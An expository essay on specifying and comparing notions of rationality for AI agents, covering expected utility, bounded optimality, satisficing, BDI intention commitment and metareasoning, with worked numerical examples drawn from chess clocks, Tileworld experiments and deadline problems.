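# How to specify and compare notions of rationality for computational agents

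## What a specification of rationality has to state

In artificial intelligence, as in economics and philosophy, a notion of rationality is a standard of assessment. It sorts actions, computations, programs or learners into acceptable and defective ones. People routinely apply such standards informally, and usually more than one. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, pointed out that someone who asserts both a statement and its contrary violates a logical standard for beliefs, while someone who keeps buying lottery tickets to get rich violates an economic standard for choices. Researchers have also proposed many standards for artificial agents. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no unified definition of a rational agent. Depending on the writer, "rational" can mean choosing as a human would, reaching the best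 outcome, or reaching a good outcome as fast as possible.

Some of these standards conflict, while others only appear to because each leaves part of the setting unstated and readers fill it in differently. To tell real conflicts from apparent ones, we first need terms for describing the setting.

### Agents, policies and programs

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), which supplies much of the formal vocabulary, defines an agent as anything that an observer chooses to view in terms of what it perceives and does. The definition deliberately doesn't require an agent to reason or have goals, so both a thermostat and a chess engine qualify. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) places both on a single scale of agency, with the chess engine further along because it plans many moves ahead.

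The environment is whatever the agent acts on and receives observations from. Formally, it consists of a set of possible states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a rule that gives what the agent observes in each state. The observation rule is needed because agents seldom observe the whole state. For example, a thermostat registers the temperature at only one spot on a wall.

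A policy maps the history of all observations and actions so far to an action. Levine writes it π(a | h), the probability of taking action a after history h. "Heat if the latest reading is below 19 degrees, otherwise do nothing" is a simple policy because it ignores all but the last entry in the history. Any policy can be pictured as an enormous lookup table, which doesn't specify how to compute its entries or how long that would take.

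A program is the code that produces a policy when it runs on a particular machine. Many disputes depend on the difference between program and policy. If a program needs three seconds to work out its response to an observation, and the environment changes every second, the resulting policy is to do nothing for stretches and then act on observations that are three seconds old. On a faster machine, the same code produces a different policy. Russell and Subramanian define the feasible policies for a machine as those that some program running on it can produce. There are far fewer feasible policies than computable ones, because computability sets no limit on how long an answer takes.

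The performance measure is the evaluator's utility function, which assigns a number to the whole history of the environment's states. The agent need not represent this function. A thermostat, for example, can be scored on comfort without having a concept of it. The measure depends on who the evaluator is. Doyle observed that a system's user may care about patience and convenience while its designer cares about salability and ease of maintenance, and that an artificial agent's own preferences may differ from both, through error or by design.

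With these pieces the score of a policy f in an environment E is

V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E)),

which means: let the policy act in the environment, take the resulting history of states, and apply the performance measure U to it. If the evaluator does not know which environment the agent will meet, the score becomes a weighted average, Σ p(E) V(f, E), with each environment weighted by its probability.

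### Expected utility

That average is one case of expected utility, the quantity at the centre of most formal standards. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) U(o),

summed over the possible outcomes o, where U(o) is the utility of the outcome and P_A(o) is its probability given the act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take the umbrella, because its expected utility of 5 is higher.

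If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank as before, with dry and unburdened best and wet worst. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. To apply an expected-utility standard, an evaluator must therefore specify how the differences in utility between outcomes compare in size, as well as how the outcomes rank. The choice of zero point and unit doesn't matter.

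### Standards, procedures and descriptions

A standard of rationality defines which choices are rational, while a decision procedure is a way of reaching a choice. Doyle stressed that the economic standard does not require an agent to calculate anything; the agent only has to choose an option that is in fact best by its preferences. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion can meet the standard without deliberating, and a fixed rule that always gives the same answer meets it whenever that answer happens to be best. Designers often want agents to choose well without calculating, because doing so takes little computation. An agent can also work through every step of an expected-utility calculation and still fail the standard if it finishes too late to act on the answer.

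A description is a claim about how an agent behaves. Expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real situations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not settle whether people should decide by it. A description that fits an agent's behaviour also does not show that the agent is rational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), following earlier critics, points out that many kinds of behaviour, including doing nothing at all, trivially count as utility maximisation. An "agent" that does nothing maximises any utility function that is highest when nothing happens. Saying that an agent maximises some utility function therefore does not evaluate the agent until someone has specified the function, preferably before looking at the behaviour.

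Some recent theory only describes agents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) characterises an agent by two numbers: the most its success rate may fall short of an optimal agent's, and the maximum goal depth, in steps that build on one another, at which that guarantee holds. It leaves out the classical rationality axioms on the grounds that current agents do not satisfy them. The two numbers measure competence but do not specify how much competence an agent ought to have.

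### The seven items

A full specification of a standard states seven things.

1. The object of the judgement. This may be a single action, the computation behind it, a whole program, or a learner. Perfect rationality (always taking the action with the highest expected utility, as if computing were free and instant) judges actions, whereas bounded optimality (running the best program the machine can run) judges programs.

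2. The environments. Levine imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner. Whenever the room gets colder, the device now makes it colder still. The same thermostat is faultless across ordinary houses and hopeless across a class that includes the rewired one. It also makes a difference whether the standard refers to the environment the agent is really in or to the one it has reason to believe in. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, choose the real one, and say so: an action counts as perfectly rational if it maximises the true value, even when that value is hidden from the agent. By that standard a driver who trusts a good map with one misprint has acted irrationally.

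3. The performance measure. Language models show what happens when two measures are in play. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that training rewards these models for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), while people judge the output for correctness and coherence. A model can do very well by the training measure and look irrational by the human one.

4. The cost model, meaning the rule by which time, memory or information processing reduces the agent's score or limits its options. Leaving this blank amounts to declaring computation free. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs up every computable environment, is the extreme case: its ideal policy maximises expected reward, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that the agent's own computation does not enter into the sum.

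5. How the agent's own choice bears on what it expects. The subscript in P_A(o) hides a decision. In its research agenda on cooperation among AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation puts an arrow from act to outcome in the formula and leaves the meaning of the arrow open, because different readings of it give different decision theories. For the umbrella every reading gives the same answer, since packing one neither causes rain nor is a sign of it. The readings diverge when somebody has predicted the choice in advance, as in Newcomb's problem.

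6. Assumptions about other agents. A chess trap that a perfect opponent would refute may still be the best try against the people who actually turn up at the tournament.

7. The horizon: one decision, or the long run. Qian and colleagues call their own perspective "local and immediate", so each move has to be the best one at the time. Suppose one lever always pays 5, and a second pays either 10 every time, with probability 1/4, or nothing ever. For a single pull the first lever is better, 5 against 2.5. Over a hundred pulls, sticking to the first lever earns 500, while trying the second once and then keeping whichever is better earns 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 495 = 621.25 on average. The first pull of the second lever is a mistake by the one-decision standard and part of the better plan by the other.

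### A chess program short of time

SixtyFour is a program for crazyhouse, a chess variant in which captured pieces can return to the board. *Exploring the Performance of Deep Residual Networks in Crazyhouse Chess* (2019) gives its rule for using the clock. With 750 seconds or more left, the program searches variations 20 plies deep (a ply is one move by one player). The depth falls in stages to 4 plies in the last minute, and with ten seconds or less the program plays its first move without searching.

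A program that skips the search can play much worse. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tested a program for ordinary chess with and without search. The same network reached 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took an estimated five seconds or slightly less. (Elo is the chess rating scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores roughly three of every four points.) Because this is a different program playing a different game, the gap gives only a rough idea of how much playing strength is lost by skipping the search.

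Suppose a program like SixtyFour has nine seconds left and twenty moves still to make. If it plays every move at once, it wins with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses. Searching for five seconds on every move would raise this to 0.95 if the clock stood still, but with the clock running the program would lose on time during its second move. It therefore plays at once. Ann, who is reviewing the game, calls this irrational because 0.6 is less than 0.95. Ben, who entered the program in the tournament, calls it rational because 0.6 is more than 0. They agree on the position, the rules, the probabilities and the value of a win, but only Ben has specified a cost model for search time. The remaining question is which specification suits the purpose, and Ann's is useful for some purposes. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), a study of human players, grades each move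 by whether it matches the engine's best, and separately treats the time left on the clock as a sign of how costly further thought was.

A third spectator, Cora, does take the clock into account. She thinks the program should have spent five seconds on this one critical move and played the rest instantly, which would have given it a 0.7 chance of winning. Ben replies that the program has no quick way to detect critical moves, and that over a season any rule that made it try would lose more games on time than it saved. Both can be right, because Cora is judging an action and Ben is judging a program. If they disagreed instead about whether the chance was really 0.7, their dispute would be factual, and some test games could settle it.

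### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Nash equilibrium

Other agents can behave differently depending on what others think of them, while a clock runs down at the same rate regardless. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom gets a better deal by confessing whatever the other does. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the row player's payoff first.

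| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more, which is positive for every q. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

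A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, because if both players cooperate, either could go from 3 to 5 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Nash equilibrium is the best-known solution concept, a rule for deciding which combinations of strategies count as rational play. Flood and Dresher seem to have regarded their game as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

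The argument for defecting requires each player to know only their own payoffs. However, it implicitly specifies the fifth item on the list by holding q fixed while comparing the two acts. If the players are two copies of one deterministic program with identical inputs, they will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each. Decision theories differ on whether a rational agent may take that into account.

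### What hangs on the choice

Russell and Subramanian describe the work of theory in AI as picking a property P, building systems that provably have it, and making sure P is something people care about. The property "eventually returns the right move" fails the last requirement, because a chess program that takes 10^50 times too long still has it. Ordinary software engineering has a milder form of this problem, since correctness usually means that the result meets its specification, and resource use is treated separately. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that this separation suits AI agents badly, because much of what they do, such as picking a tool, calling in a human supervisor or deciding when to stop, consists of allocating limited resources to a goal. It proposes organising computer science around the pursuit of goals under bounded resources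 instead.

Forecasts of how AI systems will behave also depend on the standard of rationality assumed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the claim that capable AI systems will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. His formal results assume that the agent maximises expected utility. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" about what counts as choosing means well, and he is sceptical of a common defence of it, that optimisation eliminates all other kinds of agent because they expose themselves to sure losses.

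*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how relaxing the assumption makes an agent harder to predict. Suppose an AI system reliably prefers one option to another only when the gap in expected utility exceeds a threshold λ. An observer can then rule out an option only if another option's expected utility is more than λ higher in every model of the world that the system might have. In the first version of the umbrella problem, the gap was 5 − 4 = 1. An observer who knows the walker's probabilities and utilities can predict that the walker will take the umbrella if λ is 0.5, but if λ is 2, the walker may take it or not.

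## Turning an informal definition into a formal one

Most notions of rationality start as a sentence in ordinary language, such as "a rational agent does what it believes will achieve its goals". To build a program that meets this standard, or to check whether one does, someone has to define each term precisely, and there is usually more than one way to do so.

A good formal definition of rationality meets three conditions. First, it accepts behaviour that nearly everyone finds sensible and rejects behaviour that nearly everyone finds absurd. Second, some possible agent can satisfy it. Third, it has no free parameter that an evaluator can set afterwards to make any behaviour count as rational. For example, an evaluator who can choose the utility function afterwards can pick one that makes an agent that does nothing rational.

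### Doing what achieves a goal

John McCarthy and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, worked with a principle that descends from Aristotle's practical syllogism: an agent that has a goal, and believes that some action will achieve it, should take that action. In logical form, with K for the set of sentences the agent believes, action a is rational if

K ⊢ (do(a) → g) for some goal g,

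which means that the agent's beliefs prove that doing a brings about g.

In *Being and Acting Rational*, Huhns (2003) lists four problems with acting on proof alone. Observations may be uncertain or incomplete. Several actions may provably lead to the goal, and the proofs give no reason to prefer one over another. There may be no action that provably works. Reasoning from a large set of sentences may take too long.

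A definition of rationality that requires provably successful plans excludes clear cases of rational action, because few plans can be proved to work. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock describes planning to feed his cat. Opening a can and putting a full bowl in front of the cat usually works, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose, or frightened by the dishwasher. The list of exceptions is endless, so an agent that waited for a proof would never feed the cat. Pollock instead requires only that a plan be likely to work, and weighs the value of the goal, multiplied by the probability of success, against the drawbacks of carrying out the plan.

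Suppose catching a flight is worth 100 to a traveller. A taxi gets there on time with probability 0.95 and costs 30, while a bus gets there on time with probability 0.85 and costs 3. Neither provably gets the traveller there on time. Expected value minus cost is 95 − 30 = 65 for the taxi and 85 − 3 = 82 for the bus, so the traveller should take the bus. If the flight is worth 1,000, the results are 920 for the taxi and 847 for the bus, so the traveller should take the taxi. The original principle doesn't include probabilities, costs or values for goals, so the person formalising it has to add them, along with some consistency axioms if the numbers are to represent the traveller's preferences.

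The word "believes" also needs a definition. If an agent believes everything that follows logically from K, then anyone who knows the rules of chess already knows the best move in every position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory of subjective probability, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. No agent can meet this standard in general. But if an agent believes only the sentences it has actually derived, it can avoid every requirement by deriving nothing. A workable definition therefore has to specify which inferences the agent must draw and within what time.

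Definitions also differ on what to call an agent whose beliefs are wrong. In *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, Goodwin (1993) calls an agent "rational" if it chooses commands that it predicts will achieve its goals, "predictive" if its model of the world is accurate enough for those predictions to come true, "interpretive" if it reads its sensors correctly, and "sound" if it is all three. For Goodwin, the driver who trusts a good map with one misprint is rational but not predictive, whereas Qian and colleagues would call the same driver irrational. Goodwin wrote the definitions in Z, a language for specifying software, and reports that writing the formal version often exposed omissions in the prose.

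### Stopping at a good enough option

The economist Herbert Simon wanted a standard that suits the information and computing power that organisms really have. His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means examining the options one at a time and taking the first that reaches an aspiration level.

Imagine someone looking for a flat. Five are available, and in the order of viewing they are worth 55, 72, 64, 90 and 81. Each viewing costs 5.

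| Aspiration level | Flat chosen | Viewings | Value minus search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | the second, worth 72 | 2 | 72 − 10 = 62 |
| 85 | the fourth, worth 90 | 4 | 90 − 20 = 70 |

The more demanding searcher does better here. If each viewing takes 10 off the score, the scores become 52 and 50, and the less demanding searcher does better. Both followed Simon's rule perfectly in both versions, so an evaluator who wants to rank them also needs a standard for aspiration levels.

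With an aspiration level of 95, no flat is good enough, and the informal rule doesn't cover that case. If the searcher goes back to the best flat seen, the result is 90 − 25 = 65. If the earlier flats have gone and the searcher takes the last one, the result is 81 − 25 = 56. The searcher could also lower the aspiration level during the search, which requires a rule for how fast to lower it.

Suppose an observer sees only the final choice and wants to know whether it was satisficing. If the order of viewing is fixed and a searcher who finds no satisfactory flat goes back to the best one, some aspiration level explains the choice of the first, second or fourth flat. The rule excludes the third and fifth because a better flat came before each. But if the observer may also guess the order, every choice fits, because the observer can put the chosen flat first and set the aspiration level low.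 The order and the level therefore both have to be recorded before the search begins.

One way to remove the free parameter is to derive the aspiration level. Suppose the supply of flats is endless and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A searcher who could settle for a flat worth s gains (100 − s)²/200 on average from viewing one more. Searching stops being worthwhile when that gain equals the cost of a viewing, which happens at s ≈ 68 if a viewing costs 5 and at s ≈ 55 if it costs 10. However, this searcher is maximising expected utility with search costs included, and has to know how the values of flats are distributed. Simon's agents often lack that kind of knowledge, so the derivation gives a definite standard at the price of some of what he was after. (I. J. Good's "type II" rationality, which also charges for deliberation, can be read as a standard for each decision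 or for a whole program.)

### Rational by human standards

Pollock distinguishes two kinds of agent on the website of OSCAR, his project to build an artificial rational agent. Goal-oriented agents carry out narrowly defined tasks, and it makes little difference how they do it. "Anthropomorphic" agents help people with their own thinking, so their conclusions and decisions have to be rational by human standards. A cleaning robot that covers the floor by bouncing off the walls at random may be a good goal-oriented agent. A program that advised a doctor on similar principles would be useless to her even if it were often right, because she could not follow or check its reasoning.

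Goal-oriented agents are easy to formalise, because we can specify the task and the environments and score the results. Pollock (2000), in *Rational cognition in OSCAR*, doubts that anyone can construct a similar metric for human-style rationality, and argues that such a metric would not explain rationality anyway. It would have to measure how rational the agent's individual inferences and decisions are, so its designer would already need standards for those. A formal definition of human-style rationality therefore also needs a list of norms for single steps of reasoning.

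Pollock writes in *Rational Cognition* that philosophers usually find such norms by proposing a principle and trying it on examples. Under the Nicod principle, which was once widely accepted, things that are both A and B confirm "all As are Bs", whatever A and B are. Nelson Goodman refuted it in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before the year 2000, or blue and not first examined before then. Every emerald examined before 2000 was green, and therefore also grue. By the principle, those emeralds confirmed equally that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. Together these conclusions imply that nobody will examine a new emerald from 2000 onward, which is absurd.

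To repair the principle, Goodman restricted it to "projectible" terms, which include "green" but not "grue". This keeps the clear case, but philosophers are still looking for an analysis of projectibility. Until they have one, a defender of the principle can call a term unprojectible whenever it gives an embarrassing result, so the amended principle may end up fitting everything.

"Human standards" also needs a precise definition. Pollock cites psychologists' finding that people have modus ponens built in (from "if P then Q" and P, infer Q) but not modus tollens (from "if P then Q" and not-Q, infer not-P). Under a standard that copied people exactly, having modus tollens built in would count as a fault in a machine, even though the inference is valid. Pollock therefore wants a more generic concept of rationality, without the quirks of human cognition. To decide what counts as a quirk, he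 turns to engineering, arguing that the general problem of designing a thinking agent often has only one obvious solution, which human rationality also follows. Almost any agent does need a way to withdraw conclusions when new evidence arrives, but it is harder to believe that every detail of human reasoning has a similar justification.

### Keeping and dropping commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions do something that beliefs and desires alone cannot. Intentions are partial plans that an agent commits to, so that it doesn't have to decide everything afresh at each moment. Researchers have built belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents on this idea. Informally, such an agent is rational if it keeps its commitments for as long as it should and then drops them.

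Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out to state exactly when an agent may drop a goal. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, present the theory, an agent has a "persistent goal" that p when three conditions hold:

- it has chosen that p be true later;
- it believes that p is false now;
- before it gives up the choice, it will come to believe either that p is true or that p never will be.

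An intention is a special kind of persistent goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, made intention a basic notion instead, on a par with belief and goal, which let them define several kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also lets go when it stops believing that success is possible, and an open-minded one when success is no longer among its goals. Their axiom for the single-minded agent amounts to

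INTEND(φ) → [INTEND(φ) until (BEL(φ) or not BEL(φ is still possible))].

Suppose a courier intends to deliver a parcel. If the only bridge collapses, a blindly committed courier keeps trying and a single-minded one stops. If the bridge stands but the delivery no longer serves a purpose, the single-minded courier carries on, while an open-minded one can drop the goal.

The formalism gets some clear cases right. For example, it does not imply that someone who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that this always hurts, intends to be in pain. Other clear cases go wrong. Creel and colleagues describe Munindar Singh's objection to Cohen and Levesque's theory, in which intending an action means having a persistent goal to have done it. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal has not yet been achieved, so someone who has just rung an alarm cannot intend to ring it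 again. Creel and colleagues fix this by tying each action to an outcome, so that the second ring is meant to warn whoever is within earshot now.

Singh also noticed that the theory's assumptions can guarantee that an agent's persistent goal comes true even if the agent does nothing to achieve it. The agent only needs to have accurate beliefs about the goal and never conclude that the goal is impossible. Rao and Georgeff concede a similar weakness in their own first theorems, which hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They also admit that their agents believe, and even intend, every logically valid formula, which no real machine could do.

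Loosening the rules can make them fail the remaining test, because they may no longer rule anything out. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, imagines Joe, who intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. That seems reasonable, but Cohen and Levesque's basic rule requires him to persist because the trip is neither accomplished nor impossible. If the rule also let him stop when the drawbacks become too great, Singh argues, it would amount to "keep an intention as long as it is useful", which is a tautology. With suitable utilities, it would fit any pattern of persistence. It would also require Joe to deliberate at every moment, which intentions were supposed to make unnecessary.

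Singh instead fixes the agent's level of commitment in advance, setting it equal to the utility the agent expects from the intention. If Joe's level corresponds to 200 hours of effort, he reconsiders once he has put in well over 200 hours or run out of sufficiently cheap and safe things to try. An observer who knows the level can tell when Joe has broken this rule by giving up too early.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

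A precise rule for dropping intentions doesn't specify how often an agent should check whether the rule applies. For example, one single-minded courier may look up the state of the bridge at every corner, while another does so only on reaching the river. Experiments are needed to find out which courier does better.

In *Introducing The Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated world for such experiments. A robot moves around a grid, takes tiles to holes and avoids obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version in which an agent earns points by reaching holes before they vanish. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how far the agent followed a plan before reconsidering it. Bold agents carried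 out the whole plan first, while cautious agents reconsidered at every step. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the maximum available score, so an agent that collected 260 of 400 points had an effectiveness of 0.65.

In slowly changing worlds the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent their time re-examining plans that were still good. In fast-changing worlds the cautious agents tended to do better, since they noticed when a hole had gone or a better one had appeared. Slow planning favoured boldness. Suppose a hole is ten moves away. If making a plan takes 2 time units, a bold agent arrives after 12 units, and an agent that replans before every move arrives after 30, perhaps too late. If planning takes 0.2 units, the times are 10.2 and 12. Replanning then adds only 1.8 units, and if the hole disappears after three moves, the cautious agent can turn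 back, while the bold one makes the remaining seven moves needlessly.

Martha Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match the shapes of tiles to holes. It tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials for each combination. As the world sped up, the most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one grew, peaked and then shrank. The advantage was statistically significant at every speed except the slowest, where scores varied too much from trial to trial to separate the agents, and the fastest, where both did very badly.

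Pollack presents this as a replication, and commitment did help in both sets of experiments. But her most committed agent never did worse on average than less committed ones, even in fast worlds of the kind where Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents tended to do better. The two studies defined commitment somewhat differently. Pollack's agents screened out new options that conflicted with their current plans, unless an option looked important enough to trigger an override, so even a strongly committed agent could respond to an exceptional opportunity. Her world also gave agents more to deliberate about, which probably made constant reconsideration take more time. Whether an agent should stick to its plans in a fast-changing world therefore depends on how long planning takes and what may interrupt a plan.

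## Deciding what is judged: an action, a computation or a program

A bold agent in Tileworld sometimes keeps walking towards a hole that has already vanished. Those last steps achieve nothing, even in slowly changing worlds where boldness works well overall. To call the agent rational or irrational, an evaluator first has to decide whether to judge the step, the computation that chose it, or the program. Russell and Subramanian compare four standards that differ mainly in which of these is judged, and argue that artificial intelligence should aim for the fourth, bounded optimality.

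### Four standards in one notation

As before, V(f, E) is the score of policy f in environment E, averaged if E stands for several environments. Let M be a machine and L_M the set of programs it can run. Program l running on M produces a policy, Agent(l, M), delays included, so the feasible policies are

Feasible(M) = {Agent(l, M) : l ∈ L_M}.

A perfectly rational agent follows the policy

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E),

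where "argmax" picks out whatever has the highest score, and f ranges over all policies, feasible or not. The machine doesn't appear in the formula. In tournament chess, f_opt collects the most expected points against the opposition, and it never loses on time when it could have done better by moving.

A program is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started deliberating. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game meets this standard for the position on the board, but its policy is very different from f_opt because its clock runs out before it moves. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes calculative rationality as requiring computability without limiting complexity.

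An agent is metalevel rational if it thinks in the best way for each decision. Of all the pairs of a computation and the action that computation selects, the agent's pair has the highest utility after accounting for the time spent computing. A metalevel rational chess player would analyze exactly the right variations and stop when further thought was no longer worth the time.

Bounded optimality asks for the best program:

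l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(Agent(l, M), E).

If L_M is finite, some program must meet this standard. Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, which can hold 2^(2^26) programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected tournament result, whether or not anybody can identify it. Since the feasible policies are a subset of all policies, l_opt never scores higher than f_opt. The two scores are equal when the machine is fast enough for the task, as is usually the case for a thermostat.

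### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is small enough to score under all four standards. An agent has to act by a deadline, which is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. A signal announces the deadline when it arrives, and the agent then acts on the best recommendation it has so far. If it has none, it scores 0. It can draw on three procedures:

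- r1 takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2;
- r2 takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5;
- r3 takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7.

Quality is the expected reward from acting on a procedure's recommendation. A program here is a fixed sequence of procedures. Russell and Subramanian use the example to score sequences. Their paper does not include the comparison of the four standards below, which uses only their numbers.

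None of the procedures is certain to find the best action, so the program closest to calculatively rational is one that runs r3 regardless of the deadline. It finishes in time with probability 0.3 and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

We find the bounded-optimal program by scoring the possible sequences. If the agent runs r1 and then r2, it has r1's answer after 2 seconds and r2's after 7. It therefore scores 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and 0.5 if the deadline is later.

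| Program | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| r2 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r3 | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| r1, then r2 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r1, then r3 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

Adding r3 after r2 changes nothing because r3 would finish too late, and no other order beats 0.25. Running r2 alone therefore ties for best with running r1 first. The agent has no answer half the time if it runs r2 alone and only a fifth of the time if it runs r1 first, but in the second case the answers it does have are worse on average. A performance measure that penalised having no answer would break the tie.

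A metalevel-rational agent selects the best procedure that fits each deadline, which is r1 for deadlines between 2 and 5 seconds, r2 for those between 5 and 7, and r3 for later ones. Its score is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.37. To get this score, the agent has to know the deadline in advance and choose a procedure without using any time.

A perfectly rational agent takes the best action immediately, so the deadline doesn't matter. The best action is at least as good on average as the one r3 recommends, so the agent's score is at least 0.7.

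Of these scores, a program on this machine can achieve only the 0.21 and the 0.25. Suppose the agent did learn the deadline at the start, but needed 2 seconds to pick a procedure. The three answers would then arrive after 4, 7 and 9 seconds, and the score would be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.23, which is worse than always running r2. If picking took 1 second, the score would be 0.30. The break-even point is about 1.7 seconds, so the 0.37 does not by itself justify building an agent that deliberates about its deliberation.

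### Two readings of type II rationality

I. J. Good defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". This definition doesn't specify what the agent, or its designer, is choosing among. Russell and Subramanian take Good to mean choosing among possible deliberations for one particular decision, which is metalevel rationality. They add in a footnote that he may have meant finding an agent design that keeps deliberation costs low in general, which is close to bounded optimality.

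The two readings give the same result if the designer is building the agent for a single decision in a single situation. For example, if the deadline always falls at 6 seconds, the best deliberation is to run r2 and the best program is the one that runs r2, so both score 0.5. When the deadline varies, the first reading gives a score of 0.37 and the second gives 0.25.

That whole gap comes from knowing the deadline in advance. An agent that chose its deliberation perfectly and instantly, but knew only that the deadline was somewhere between 0 and 10 seconds, would also score 0.25. So a careful statement of metalevel rationality has to specify what the agent knows when it chooses what to think about.

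Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, give such a statement. Their agent doesn't know in advance what its computations will show. At each point it has a list of results so far, and it can either run another computation at a cost of c or stop and take the action that now looks best. The value of a way of deliberating is

E[max_i μ_i − cN],

where μ_i is the estimated utility of action i when the agent stops, and N is the number of computations it has run.

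Suppose an agent can choose a familiar option that succeeds half the time, or an untried one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without any simulation, either option is worth 0.5. If one simulation of the untried option succeeds, which happens half the time, the agent's estimate of its success rate rises to 2/3 and the agent chooses it. Otherwise the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent chooses the familiar option. The average payoff is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 ≈ 0.583, so the simulation is worth running if it subtracts less than 0.083 from the payoff. For problems of this kind, Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where λ is the success rate of the familiar option and c is the amount each simulation subtracts from the payoff. With λ = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the limit is 22.

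One shortcut is to run a computation only if its own expected benefit justifies it. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever this shortcut recommends continuing, the optimal rule does too, but the shortcut often stops too soon. If the familiar option succeeds 80% of the time, no single simulation can change the agent's choice, since one success raises the estimate for the untried option only to 2/3. Four successes in a row would raise it to 5/6. An agent that simulates until the first failure or the fourth success sees four successes one time in five, for an average gain of about 0.0067. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.001, the expected reduction is only about 0.0021, so the simulations are worth running.

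Working out the optimal stopping rule also takes computation. Hay and colleagues show that the time needed grows with 1/c², where c is the penalty for each simulation, so halving c roughly quadruples the planning time. Their formula penalises simulations but not planning. One way to justify this is to do the planning once, in advance, and store the result as a table that specifies whether to continue for each count of successes and failures. The agent then runs a fixed program that its designer has optimised for many decisions, as in the second reading of Good.

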